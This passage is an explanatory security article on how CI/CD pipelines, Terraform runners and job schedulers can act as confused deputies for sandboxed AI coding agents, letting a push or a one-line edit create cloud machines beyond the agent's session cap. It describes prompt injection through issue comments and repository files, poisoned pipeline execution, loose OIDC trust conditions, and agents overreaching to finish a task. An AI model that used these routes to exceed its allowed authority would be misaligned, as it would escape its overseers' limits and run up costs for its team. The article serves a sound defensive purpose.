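# CI/CD pipelines, infrastructure-as-code and job schedulers as confused deputies for AI agents

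## What a confused deputy is, and which automation acts for an agent

In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts on others' requests with its own authority. It becomes a confused deputy when a request leads it to use a right that the caller lacks. The idea comes from the time-sharing computers of the 1970s. It also applies to modern software development, where an AI agent (a system that works on a task by using tools to do things like edit files and run commands) commonly passes its work to automation with much broader access than its own. Even if the agent has no cloud provider credentials, its work can cause the automation to rent machines and incur charges.

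### The automation, and an agent that uses it

The automation starts from a repository, where a team keeps its code and the history of every change. A commit is one recorded change. Developers and agents usually put their commits on a branch, a separate line of work, and "push" that branch to the server that hosts the repository. A pull request proposes adding the branch's changes to the main line of code, and a merge adds them.

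A CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment) builds, tests and deploys code when something happens in the repository, such as a push or a merge. A workflow file specifies what the pipeline runs, when, and with which permissions. On GitHub Actions, these files are in a fixed folder of the repository itself, according to *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on agents inside pipelines. The runner is the machine or service that runs the job.

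Infrastructure-as-code means files that describe cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. A tool such as Terraform reads these files and creates, changes or deletes the real resources to match. A job scheduler, such as Slurm, Kubernetes or AWS Batch, accepts jobs and assigns them to machines, and a workflow engine runs a series of such steps in order. Each of these programs logs in to other systems with a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person and has its own permissions.

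Suppose an agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine, with four virtual processors (vCPUs). A session cap limits each session to two hours and $20. The agent has no cloud keys, and outside the container it may only push branches, open pull requests and submit jobs to a scheduler. Judged by its own permissions, the worst it can do is waste the time and money allowed by the cap.

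The example is invented, but commercial products come close to it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a proxy that keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the agent's machine and lets the agent push only to the session's working branch. Mistral AI's *Limits and lifecycle* gives a maximum session length of 24 hours, but the branches and pull requests stay in the repository after the session ends.

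What happens to the agent's work after the push varies more. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents and found that two require a person to act before a merge, one only advises it, and one describes an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold set by a person. This shows what vendors document, not what teams do. By default, GitHub also holds back the pipeline on Copilot's pushes until a person with write access approves the run because, it says, workflows "can be privileged and have access to sensitive secrets". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval to get faster feedback.

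### Hardy's compiler

In his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file named STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

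The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler then requested that the operating system open BILL. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds none that works. The compiler cannot refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX either, since somebody with proper access to that directory may want output in it. Refusing BILL alone leaves the other sensitive files open, and would mean changing the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The underlying trouble, in Hardy's account, is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user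 who started it and the licence, and had no way to state which of them it meant to use when it opened a file. (Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it.)

### The definition, with the agent as caller

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

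1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

Gallo's conditions require neither malice nor a software bug. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gives an earlier and narrower formal definition, in which the problem is an attack and an adversary reaches a resource through a trusted component. Gallo's version suits agents better, because an agent can start fifty machines by mistake with no adversary involved.

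Here, the agent is U and the pipeline, Terraform runner or scheduler is D. For example, o could be "create" and r could be "virtual machines in the team's cloud account". The agent in the container lacks this privilege, but the pipeline's service account may well have it. The agent makes its request by pushing a commit. If the commit causes machines to start, and nobody had entitled the agent to cause that, the pipeline is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

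| Deputy | What the caller supplies | Authority that does the work | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | A file name | Home files license | Overwritten billing records |
| CI/CD pipeline | A commit or pull request | Tokens and secrets of the pipeline job | Deployed code, new cloud resources |
| Terraform runner | A changed infrastructure file | The runner's cloud credentials | New machines, networks or databases |
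| Workflow engine or scheduler | A job | Service accounts of the engine or cluster | Machines assigned to the job, or added for it |

Modern deputies are more dangerous than Hardy's compiler because a commit can contain the commands that the pipeline executes, whereas Hardy's user could choose only the target of a write. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent in a sandboxed container that writes scripts and triggers workflows, which run with production credentials, network access and deployment permissions. Goel calls the pipeline's role "privilege amplification". The scenario is hypothetical, but every part of it is ordinary, and it requires no vulnerability in any of the systems.

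### When the agent itself is the deputy

Most writing about agents and confused deputies treats the agent as the deputy, rather than the automation that acts for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a variant of the problem. In prompt injection, text in a web page, an issue or a document steers an agent that reads it. Under the review's analysis, the agent holds the user's credentials, and whoever wrote the hostile text is the caller who uses them through the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also applies the term to agents that carry out unauthorised actions with legitimate credentials.

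The two arrangements can be told apart by whose credentials were used to do the damage. If a misled agent deletes a database with a key from its own environment, the agent is the deputy, and removing the key would have prevented the loss. If the agent has no such key and a pipeline deletes the database after the agent pushes, the pipeline is the deputy. Isolating the agent's container more strictly then helps little, because the agent must be able to push to be useful.

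An agent can be both a deputy and a caller in the same incident. For example, an agent might follow instructions in a misleading issue comment and commit a change, which the pipeline then runs with its own service account. The agent is a deputy for the comment's author and a caller of the pipeline. The agents that *GitInject* examines instead run inside the pipeline, where their job includes reading text from outside contributors.

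### Effective authority

A list of the agent's permissions is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can bring about. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and "authority" for the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but if Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read it.

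For an agent A, effective authority is everything it can bring about in this wider sense:

E(A) = Priv(A) ∪ S(A, D₁) ∪ … ∪ S(A, Dₙ)

Priv(A) is the agent's own set of rights. D₁ to Dₙ are the deputies that accept its requests, and S(A, D) is the set of effects that deputy D will produce on a request from A, including effects D produces by passing a request on. For example, a commit may start a pipeline, the pipeline may start a Terraform run, the run may create a cluster, and the cluster's scheduler may accept jobs. Each link has its own service account, but if the agent can start the chain with a push, the whole chain is part of the agent's effective authority.

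S(A, D) is usually smaller than the set of everything D can do. For example, a pipeline may only run tests even though its service account could administer the entire cloud account. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a loose bound on authority, based only on how permissions are arranged, from a tighter one that also accounts for how the programs behave. The tighter bound is more useful, but it depends on the deputy's behaviour staying fixed, and an agent that can edit the workflow file or the scripts it calls may be able to change that behaviour.

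Other people can also change an agent's effective authority. In Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list discussion of the words "permission" and "authority", Alan Karp pointed out that a caller's authority changes when the program it invokes changes its behaviour, even if the caller's permission stays the same. For example, a maintainer who adds a deployment step to a workflow enlarges the effective authority of every agent whose push triggers that workflow, but the change doesn't appear in any access list for those agents.

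*Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments* (Murray and Lowe, 2007) demonstrated the blind spot on Hardy's own scenario. Conventional analyses, which compute the permissions a program can acquire, miss the vulnerability, but an automated analysis of the effects a program can cause detects it. An audit of the agent in the container would fail in the same way, finding no cloud permissions and reporting no cloud risk. But if the team's pipeline builds a test environment of ten machines for every pull request, the agent's effective authority includes creating ten machines per pull request. The $20 cap does not count them because it meters the session, not the cloud account.

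### How the request comes about

An agent can send a costly request for at least three reasons. It may make a mistake, as when an agent asked to correct a region setting copies a configuration that specifies 50 machines and the team wanted five. It may be following an injected prompt, as with the issue comment. Or it may go too far to complete its task, as when an agent told to finish a slow benchmark decides that four vCPUs are too few and submits the work as a job for 64 machines.

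*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers terms for sorting these cases. Among other properties, it requires that the instruction behind a secure action come from an authenticated source and that the action serve the user's objective. A prompt injection violates both properties, while a plain error violates only the second. The benchmark job is hard to classify because it seems to satisfy both, since the user gave the instruction and the 64 machines do serve the objective. But it exceeds a limit on how the agent may pursue the objective, which nobody wrote into the task, and defences that look for hostile text will not catch it.

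Goel reports a small test of an agent built on GPT-5.1 with five tools, including one that ran pipelines. The agent went through four scenarios ten times each without safeguards. It chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in 40% of runs and followed instructions planted in repository files in 90%. In the scenario where pipeline scripts leaked secrets, all ten runs ended unsafely. These results show that the failures happen, but they are very little evidence of how often they happen in ordinary work, because the test used one model, ten runs per scenario, and scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out. None of the scenarios measured cloud spending.

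A pipeline acting as deputy handles a commit the same way whether the agent made a mistake, followed a planted comment or was overzealous, because the commit looks the same in each case.

### Confused, or over-delegated?

The term "confused deputy" is open to a reasonable objection. The owners wrote the workflow file, chose the service account and allowed the agent to push, so when the agent's push leads the pipeline to start machines, the pipeline is doing what they configured. On this view, the owners delegated too much, and "over-delegated" would be more accurate than "confused".

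The formal literature gives the objection some support. Gallo refines the four conditions by also asking whether the requester was entitled to cause the effect, even if unable to perform it directly. Moving money for a customer who has no access to banking systems, as a payment service does, is legitimate delegation. Rajani and colleagues likewise exclude code whose owner has explicitly agreed to act on another's behalf. If a team sets up its pipeline to create a test environment for every pull request, including those from agents, then an agent is entitled to trigger one. The pipeline is then not a confused deputy, even if the bill is unwelcome.

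Hardy's compiler, however, was also doing what its owners had configured it to do. Hardy says the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. So a configuration that grants too much can create a confused deputy. Owners also tend to consent to a kind of request, not to every effect it might have. A team that lets its pipeline deploy reviewed changes has not agreed to let an agent start fifty machines from an unreviewed branch, even if the service account permits both.

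Cutting a deputy's rights down to what its job requires fixes over-delegation, but it doesn't fully fix a confused deputy. In Hardy's case, the compiler needed to write only one file, STAT, but its licence covered the whole directory. A narrower licence would have saved BILL, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) retells the story with a compiler that has every right to write to BILL, and the damage is the same, because the compiler uses a proper right for the wrong purpose. A deployment pipeline always faces this problem because it must be able to create machines. Trimming its service account can't remove that right, so something must still decide which requests may use it.

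## How a CI/CD pipeline turns a pushed commit into cloud access

Whether a request may use a GitHub Actions pipeline's right to create machines depends on the event that starts the run, the commit that supplies the workflow file, the permissions written in that file, and a condition stored in the cloud account. GitHub Actions has no single check that decides this. An agent that can push a branch controls only some of the four factors.

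Suppose the agent in the container from the earlier example pushes its work to a branch named agent/fix-tests in the repository example-org/shop, whose default branch (the main line of code) is main. On every push, the team's workflow runs the tests against a temporary environment of ten machines. The pipeline creates these machines using a cloud role, a set of permissions in the cloud account that a program can take on for a limited time.

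### One push, step by step

The push uses only the agent's own authority to write to a branch. GitHub registers the push as an event and looks for workflow files that list `push` as a trigger. By default, every user with write access can start workflows this way (GitHub, 2026). GitHub has introduced workflow execution protections, which are rules on who may trigger workflows and through which events. With them, a team can let an agent contribute code without letting it start pipelines, and administrators can write rules for Copilot specifically. GitHub says the protections are now generally available, but rules about particular actors exist only where an administrator has written them.

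Whether a push starts a pipeline also depends on the credential the agent uses. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that most events created with a pipeline job's own repository token start no further runs, which prevents endless loops. An agent inside a pipeline job therefore starts no runs when it pushes with that token, and if it uses the token to open a pull request, the resulting runs wait for a person's approval. If the agent uses a personal access token or a GitHub App token instead, its pushes and pull requests start workflows without that wait.

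For a push, GitHub then reads the workflow file from the pushed commit, not from main, so an unmerged workflow can still run, as GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* confirms. An agent that is allowed to edit the file therefore controls its commands, its triggers and the permissions that the job requests. Even if a team has limited its deployment workflow to pushes on main, the agent can remove that limit on its own branch, because the limit is a line in the same file.

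A runner then executes the job. On a GitHub-hosted runner, GitHub supplies a virtual machine and the repository's owner pays for usage beyond the free allowance. The agent's code is no longer confined to the agent's container or limited by its $20 session cap. GitHub (2026) said in its March roadmap that these runners had unrestricted outbound network access and announced a firewall for them. GitHub reports that the firewall's technical preview logs traffic but does not yet block it.

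Each job receives a repository token named `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The token's rights come from the repository's settings and the `permissions` lines in the workflow file, so the token can have more rights than the account that pushed the commit. For example, an agent product may restrict its agent to one branch. But if the workflow file gives the job write access to the repository's contents, code that the agent committed can use the job's token to write to any branch without protection rules.

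The job may also need secrets, such as passwords and keys, which the team stores in GitHub's settings and the workflow file refers to by name. Teams can attach a secret to an organisation, a repository or an environment, which is a named deployment target, such as Production, with its own rules. A job on agent/fix-tests can use a repository secret just as a job on main can. GitHub acknowledged in its roadmap that this made secrets "difficult to use safely" and set out a plan to bind them to particular branches or workflows, so that a modified workflow would receive none.

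Many teams store no cloud key at all and use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity with signed tokens. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* documents GitHub's side of the exchange, which runs as follows:

1. The workflow file gives the job the permission `id-token: write`. Without it, the job cannot request an identity token.
2. The job requests the token. GitHub fills it with claims about the run, including the repository, the branch, the triggering event and the account that started it, and signs it.
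3. The job sends the token to the cloud provider and names the role it wants.
4. The provider checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's trust conditions, which are rules about the claims that a token must contain.
5. If everything matches, the provider returns temporary credentials for the role.

The job now has the role's authority, and its commands can create the ten machines. The agent may control the permission in the first step and the choice of role in the third, but only GitHub can write the claims. This is an improvement over a stored key, which would work from anywhere until somebody revoked it. The claims describe where the code came from but not what it will do, so apart from identifiers such as the commit's, the token for a commit that starts ten machines is the same as the token for one that starts a thousand. The machines keep running after the credentials expire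 unless something deletes them.

### Triggers compared

Besides a push, a pull request can start a workflow. It can come from a branch of the same repository or from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account. A workflow that uses the `pull_request_target` trigger also responds to pull requests, but it runs with different code and more authority. The `workflow_dispatch` trigger lets a person or program start a workflow on demand. A timer can also start one, using the workflow file on the default branch. The table gives GitHub's defaults for a job that names no environment.

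| Trigger | Source of the workflow file and of the code checked out by default | Repository token | Stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | The pushed commit | Can write, if the file or settings allow it | Repository and organisation secrets |
| Pull request from a branch | A trial merge of the branch into its target | Can write, if the file or settings allow it | Repository and organisation secrets |
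| Pull request from a fork | A trial merge of the fork's branch into its target | Read-only | None |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch | Can write, if the file or settings allow it | Repository and organisation secrets |
| Manual dispatch | The branch or tag that the caller selects | Can write, if the file or settings allow it | Repository and organisation secrets |

GitHub gives fork pull requests so little access because a stranger may have written everything in them, including the workflow file. The read-only token also prevents the OIDC exchange, which requires a write permission. But the administrator of a private repository can choose to have GitHub send secrets and write tokens to fork pull requests, according to RunsOn, a company that sells runners.

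An agent normally works on a branch inside the team's own repository, and it needs write access to push there. GitHub's defaults are based on write access, so they treat the agent as a trusted collaborator regardless of what web pages or issue comments it has read. GitHub makes one exception, for Dependabot, its own program that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. Dependabot also pushes to branches in the repository, but GitHub treats its pull requests as if they came from a fork. A team can put a coding agent in much the same position by having it work from a real fork, but its tests then cannot use secrets.

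The `pull_request_target` trigger has caused the most trouble. GitHub designed it for tasks such as labelling a stranger's pull request, which require a token with write access but don't require running the stranger's code. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes how teams run that code anyway. To test a fork's code with a secret available, they tell the workflow to fetch the code, and the next command runs it with the repository's full authority.

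GitHub has tightened this trigger three times. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that, from December 8, 2025, the workflow file would always come from the default branch. Before then, outdated and vulnerable copies on other branches could still run. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of checkout, the standard step that copies code onto the runner, that blocks the most common ways of fetching a fork's code in workflows using this trigger. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that the trigger would be blocked by default in public repositories.

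These changes do little about an agent with write access to a company's private repository. The default block does not apply to private repositories, and the new checkout step does not restrict pull requests from the same repository. Measurements of the problem also focus on outsiders. The Hacker News reported on a penetration-testing company's scan of about 30,000 high-impact repositories, which found more than 300 (about 1%) that an outsider with a free account could fully exploit. The scan did not measure how many pipelines would give cloud access to a contributor who can already push, which is the relevant number for agents.

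A manual dispatch works only if the workflow file exists on the default branch, but the run uses the version on the selected branch. The agent in the container has no permission to dispatch workflows, but its code may be able to do so once it runs in a job. Actions taken with the repository token normally do not start further runs, but dispatches are an exception, so a test script can start another workflow if the job's token has permission to manage workflows.

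The `workflow_run` trigger starts one workflow when another finishes. According to GitHub's documentation, the later workflow can access secrets and tokens with write permission even if the earlier one could not. GitHub limits these chains to three levels. The later workflow can become a confused deputy if it acts on files the earlier one left behind, so GitHub advises workflow authors to treat those files as untrusted data. In June 2026, GitHub also made the cache that workflows share read-only for less trusted triggers, because attackers had used cached files to get from a less privileged workflow into a more privileged one.

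### Loose and tight trust conditions

A role's trust conditions usually test two claims. The audience claim says for whom GitHub issued the token, and by default it contains the address of the repository's owner. The subject claim is a string that identifies the repository and one further fact about the run. For example-org/shop, it takes one of these forms:

- `repo:example-org/shop:environment:Production`, if the job names the environment Production
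- `repo:example-org/shop:pull_request`, if a pull request event started the run and the job names no environment
- `repo:example-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main`, for other runs on the branch main whose job names no environment

For repositories created after July 15, 2026, the string also includes numeric identifiers, so that nobody can take over an abandoned name and inherit its access. The examples here use the older, shorter format.

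Suppose the team gives the role a loose condition, `repo:example-org/shop:*`, in which the asterisk matches any text. A tight condition would be `repo:example-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main`, with no asterisk. If each job has the `id-token: write` permission and the audience is correct, the two conditions give these results:

| What happens | End of the subject claim | Loose condition | Tight condition |
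|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes to agent/fix-tests | `ref:refs/heads/agent/fix-tests` | Role granted | Refused |
| The agent opens a pull request from that branch | `pull_request` | Role granted | Refused |
| A job on the agent's branch names the environment Production | `environment:Production` | Role granted, if the environment admits the branch | Refused |
| Somebody merges the branch into main | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Role granted | Role granted |

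Under the loose condition, the agent's effective authority includes the role's rights from its first push. Under the tight condition, it includes them only if the agent can push to main or merge into it. Editing the workflow file doesn't get around this, since GitHub derives the branch name from the event. Access to the role under the tight condition therefore depends on who can change main, which is a matter for branch protection and human review.

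With the tight condition, the team's tests can no longer use this role to create their ten machines before a merge. The condition also blocks a job on main that names an environment, because the environment's name replaces the branch in the subject. Teams that use environments must therefore write the condition for the environment instead.

That change can reopen the role to unmerged code. Mechanical Rock's *Bypassing Github branch protection with Environments* (2023) contrasts the two designs. With a condition on a protected branch, code reaches the role only after review. With a condition on `environment:Production`, the subject contains no branch, so a job on any branch can match it by naming the environment. To prevent this, the environment needs its own rule that admits only main. Since December 2025, GitHub has applied such rules to the reference on which a run executes. For a pull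 request, that is the trial merge, so the job can't use an environment restricted to main. Because the cloud account no longer enforces the branch restriction, an administrator who removes the rule in GitHub opens the role to every branch that can run a workflow, without any change in the cloud account.

Conditions can also be looser than the one in the example. GitHub documents a template that reduces the subject to the name of the repository's owner. If a role requires only that name, jobs in any of the owner's repositories that use the template can obtain it, so an agent that maintains the documentation site could get the same role as the deployment pipeline.

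A condition can also require the main-branch version of a particular reusable workflow (a file that other workflows call). The agent can then write any workflow on its branch, but it obtains the role only by calling the approved file. The token also identifies the account that started the run, so a team could refuse the agent's account if the cloud provider supports testing that claim. This fails if the agent pushes from a developer's account, or if a person merges the agent's commit, because the token then identifies that person's account.

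### Poisoned pipeline execution

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, uses the term "poisoned pipeline execution" for making a pipeline run commands by changing the repository. OWASP lists it as CICD-SEC-4 in its top ten risks for pipelines. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* explains that the attacker has access to the repository but not to the build environment. The agent in the container has the same access, whether or not anything hostile is involved.

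In the direct form, the caller changes the workflow file itself. In the indirect form, the caller changes only something that file refers to, such as a build script. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* draws the same distinction. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* adds a public form, which corresponds to the fork pull requests described above.

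Attackers have used the direct form on a large scale. In the GhostAction campaign of September 2025, intruders with write access added a workflow that ran on every push and sent the repository's secrets to their own server. Wiz's *GhostAction campaign* reports 817 affected repositories and 3,325 stolen secrets, including cloud keys. ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a May 2026 campaign that injected code into development workflows. The Hacker News reported that in October 2026 the security company Socket counted more than 500 accounts that had committed a malicious workflow to tens of thousands of repositories within days. GitHub now holds suspicious runs until someone approves them, according to TechRepublic.

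The people behind these campaigns wanted credentials, and no report describes an AI agent pushing the commits or anyone starting machines. The cases do show that write access to a repository is often enough to reach its secrets without exploiting a flaw in GitHub.

GitHub rejects edits to workflow files from an app or access token that lacks a separate permission for them. Withholding that permission from the agent stops it from committing the direct form, but not the indirect one.

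Suppose the workflow file runs `make test`. This command follows instructions in the Makefile, which call a script that creates the test environment and contains the line `machines = 10`. While investigating a failure that appears only under heavy load, the agent changes the 10 to 200. The workflow file, branch, trigger and `id-token` permission stay the same, so under the loose trust condition the job still receives the role and creates 200 machines.

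The team could add the Makefile and the script to the list of forbidden files, but the list would keep growing. GitHub's guidance on `pull_request_target` warns that build and test commands, package installation, configuration files and dependencies can all execute code that arrives with a pull request. The tests and the program under test are also code. A test pipeline exists to run what the developer has changed, so an agent that isn't allowed to change anything the pipeline runs can't do its job.

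Monitoring for attacks is unlikely to help either. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* suggests looking for runs from forks that combine signs such as encoded text in commit messages with a risky trigger or heavy use of secrets. A readable commit that changes one number on an ordinary branch shows none of these signs.

Forbidding edits to workflow files still has some value. In the direct form, a caller who rewrites the workflow file can request more permissions and name every secret that the repository offers to that branch. In the indirect form, the caller's code initially has only what the unmodified job already had, so its reach depends on which credentials are present in the job that runs unreviewed code. A workflow can grant `id-token: write` to one job and withhold it from the others. This is worth doing because any process in a job with that permission can request the identity token,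 using environment variables that are available throughout the job. If the job that runs the tests has no secrets, no `id-token: write` permission and a read-only repository token, the edited script fails when it tries to create machines.

Reusable workflows are limited for the same reason. Even if only the approved workflow file can assume the role, the agent's script still receives the role when that file runs `make test` on the agent's branch. Restricting the role to the main branch blocks the script only until somebody merges it, after which the script, including the number 200, is part of the trusted code.

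### GitLab CI

GitLab's pipelines follow the same pattern. On a push, GitLab reads the workflow file from the pushed commit, by default `.gitlab-ci.yml` in the repository's top folder. A project can instead use a file kept in another project, where the agent has no write access. The agent then can't edit the workflow file, but it can still change what the pipeline runs if that file calls scripts from the agent's branch.

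GitLab calls stored secrets CI/CD variables. A team can mark a variable as protected, so that pipelines triggered by ordinary pushes receive it only on protected branches and tags. A job on the unprotected branch agent/fix-tests then runs without it. By default, the pipeline for a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) from a fork runs in the fork, with the fork's variables and runners, unless a member of the parent project starts it in the parent project.

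GitLab's job token has the rights of the user who started the pipeline, but only for part of GitLab's API. A pipeline using this token is hardly a confused deputy, because the user already has those rights. This limit does not apply to cloud access, because GitLab jobs can also exchange a signed identity token for a cloud role. The role's trust conditions on project and branch matter as much as they do on GitHub.

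### Self-hosted runners

Both services let an organisation run jobs on its own machines, called self-hosted runners. These can give a job authority that appears in neither the workflow file nor the trust conditions. If the runner is a cloud virtual machine, it may have a service account attached, which every process on the machine can normally use. A job from agent/fix-tests then has cloud access without any OIDC exchange, and tight trust conditions on other roles don't limit that access. The runner may also be able to reach databases and internal services that a GitHub-hosted machine could not. On GitHub, the workflow file selects the runner by label, so an agent that can edit the file can send its job to any self-hosted runner the repository is allowed to use.

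Reusing a runner adds another risk. If its disk persists between jobs, a script from the agent's branch can leave files or processes behind, and the next job may be a deployment from main with more privileged credentials. For privileged workflows, GitHub advises isolating self-hosted runners from internal resources and not reusing them between runs. GitHub's identity token also includes a claim that distinguishes GitHub-hosted runners from self-hosted ones, and access to a role can depend on that claim where the cloud provider allows it. This check protects the role, but not the service account attached to the runner.

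With self-hosted runners, an agent can also cause machines to be created without any credentials in the job. Many organisations let their pool of runners grow with the queue of waiting jobs. If an agent edits the workflow so that its tests run as 100 parallel jobs, the software that manages the pool may use its own service account to start up to 100 machines.

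## How infrastructure-as-code runners turn a changed file into running machines

A commit to infrastructure-as-code can start machines without containing a command to start them, which a pipeline script would need. The agent edits a description of what should exist, and a runner with its own cloud credentials computes which requests to send to the cloud provider.

### From a file to a machine

A Terraform configuration has a block for each kind of resource the team wants, and the blocks describe an end state. HashiCorp, which develops Terraform, says in its overview *What is Terraform?* that users don't need to write the steps for reaching that state, because Terraform derives the order from the dependencies between resources. Terraform also records the real resources it manages in a state file.

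Providers are plugins that translate the blocks into calls to a cloud's programming interface (API). HashiCorp's *How Terraform works with plugins* describes them as executable programs that run as separate processes and log in to the cloud themselves. In automated use, the cycle has four steps, which HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* sets out:

1. `terraform init` reads the configuration and prepares the working directory, which includes installing the providers that the configuration requires.
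2. `terraform plan` checks the current condition of the existing resources, compares it with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.
3. A person reviews the list.
4. `terraform apply` makes the changes.

When Terraform runs in automation, it does not enforce the third step. At a terminal, `terraform apply` shows the plan and waits for the user to type "yes". A pipeline has nobody at the terminal, so it usually passes a saved plan file to `terraform apply`, which carries out the plan without asking. The pipeline can also use the `-auto-approve` option, which makes Terraform compute a new plan and apply it immediately. HashiCorp recommends automatic approval only for non-critical infrastructure.

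OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, has the same cycle. Its *Command* page for `tofu plan` describes the same comparison and separation from `tofu apply`, so what follows about Terraform is also true of OpenTofu.

### Why the runner's credentials are broad

The provider logs in with whatever credentials the runner makes available. Atlantis, an open-source application, runs Terraform on its own server for pull requests. Atlantis' *Provider Credentials* lists the usual sources: a role or service account attached to that server, environment variables, or a file with keys. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, divides infrastructure into workspaces, each with its own variables and state. A workspace can store fixed cloud keys as variables or exchange a signed identity token for a temporary role, as a GitHub Actions job does.

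HCP Terraform's token describes the run differently from GitHub's, however. In HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider*, the subject claim has this form:

`organization:ORG_NAME:project:PROJECT_NAME:workspace:WORKSPACE_NAME:run_phase:RUN_PHASE`

The run phase is either `plan` or `apply`. The string contains no branch or author, so a condition on it, unlike the tight GitHub condition, can't separate `main` from `agent/fix-tests`. Access to the role therefore depends on which commits the workspace runs.

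HashiCorp's *AWS quick setup* leaves the role's permissions to the team, which must attach policies that let Terraform provision the workspace's infrastructure. If the configuration for example-org/shop contains virtual machines, a network, a load balancer, a database and DNS records, the role must be able to create, read, change and delete all of them. If it lacks a permission for one of these resources, the apply fails there, possibly after creating others. A team that expects to add a message queue next month has a reason to include permissions for queues now. HashiCorp also lets several workspaces share one role, which must then cover the resources in all of them.

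Even a role restricted to exactly the right resource types doesn't limit how many machines the runner can create, because cloud permissions generally specify operations and kinds of resources, not amounts. In Gallo's notation, creating virtual machines is a single privilege (o, r), whether the runner uses it twice or 200 times.

### Two machines become 200

Suppose the Terraform files in example-org/shop include this block for the machines that process orders:

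```
resource "aws_instance" "worker" {
  count         = 2
  ami           = var.worker_image
  instance_type = var.worker_type
}
```

The agent has to clear a backlog of orders. It changes the machine count from 2 to 200, commits the file and opens a pull request. Somebody merges it, and the team's runner applies every change on main. The runner finds two machines where the configuration now specifies 200, plans to create 198 more, and creates them using its own cloud role. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* gives a default limit of ten concurrent operations, which spreads the work over time but does not reduce the total.

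At an illustrative $4 per machine per hour, the bill rises from $8 to $800 an hour. The machines then cost $20, the agent's entire session cap, every 90 seconds, even though the agent has called no cloud API.

If someone deletes the extra machines by hand, the next apply creates them again because the file still specifies 200. Someone also has to correct the file, and the runner has to apply the correction. The runner also deletes machines to match the file, so an agent that changes 2 to 0 causes it to delete both machines.

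The Terraform MCP server connects AI models to Terraform. In its notes on the server, HashiCorp lists hallucination, where a model supplies wrong values, among the threats and recommends always validating data before applying changes.

The number of machines is often not in the resource block at all. The table shows the same effect from edits in other places.

| Edit | What the apply does | Cost per hour |
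|---|---|---|
| `count` from 2 to 200 in the resource block | Creates 198 machines | From $8 to $800 |
| `worker_count` from 2 to 200 in a variables file | Creates 198 machines | From $8 to $800 |
| Default count from 2 to 10 in a module that 20 services use | Creates 8 machines for each service | From $160 to $800 |
| Autoscaling maximum from 4 to 200, with a minimum of 2 | Changes a setting and creates no machines | Still $8 when idle, but up to $800 under load instead of $16 |

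A variables file contains only names and values, so the change in the pull request is a single line such as `worker_count = 200`. The surrounding lines need not show the machine type or that the number refers to machines. Teams often keep one variables file per environment, and the same line may be harmless in a test environment with tiny machines but expensive in production.

A module is a reusable group of resource blocks that many configurations can call. When the agent raises a default in the module, services that use the module's current version pick up the new value at their next run, unless they set their own. Services pinned to an older version don't change until someone updates the version. The agent edits none of the 20 services' own files, and no single plan lists more than eight new machines. If each service has its own workspace, 20 different roles create the 160 extra machines,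 and all 20 roles are part of the agent's effective authority.

An autoscaling group is a set of machines that the cloud provider grows or shrinks with the load, between a minimum and a maximum. Here the Terraform run only raises the maximum, so a reviewer who scans the plan for new machines finds none. The cloud's autoscaling service creates the machines when traffic arrives, possibly weeks after the agent's session and the runner's credentials have expired.

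### Code that runs during a plan

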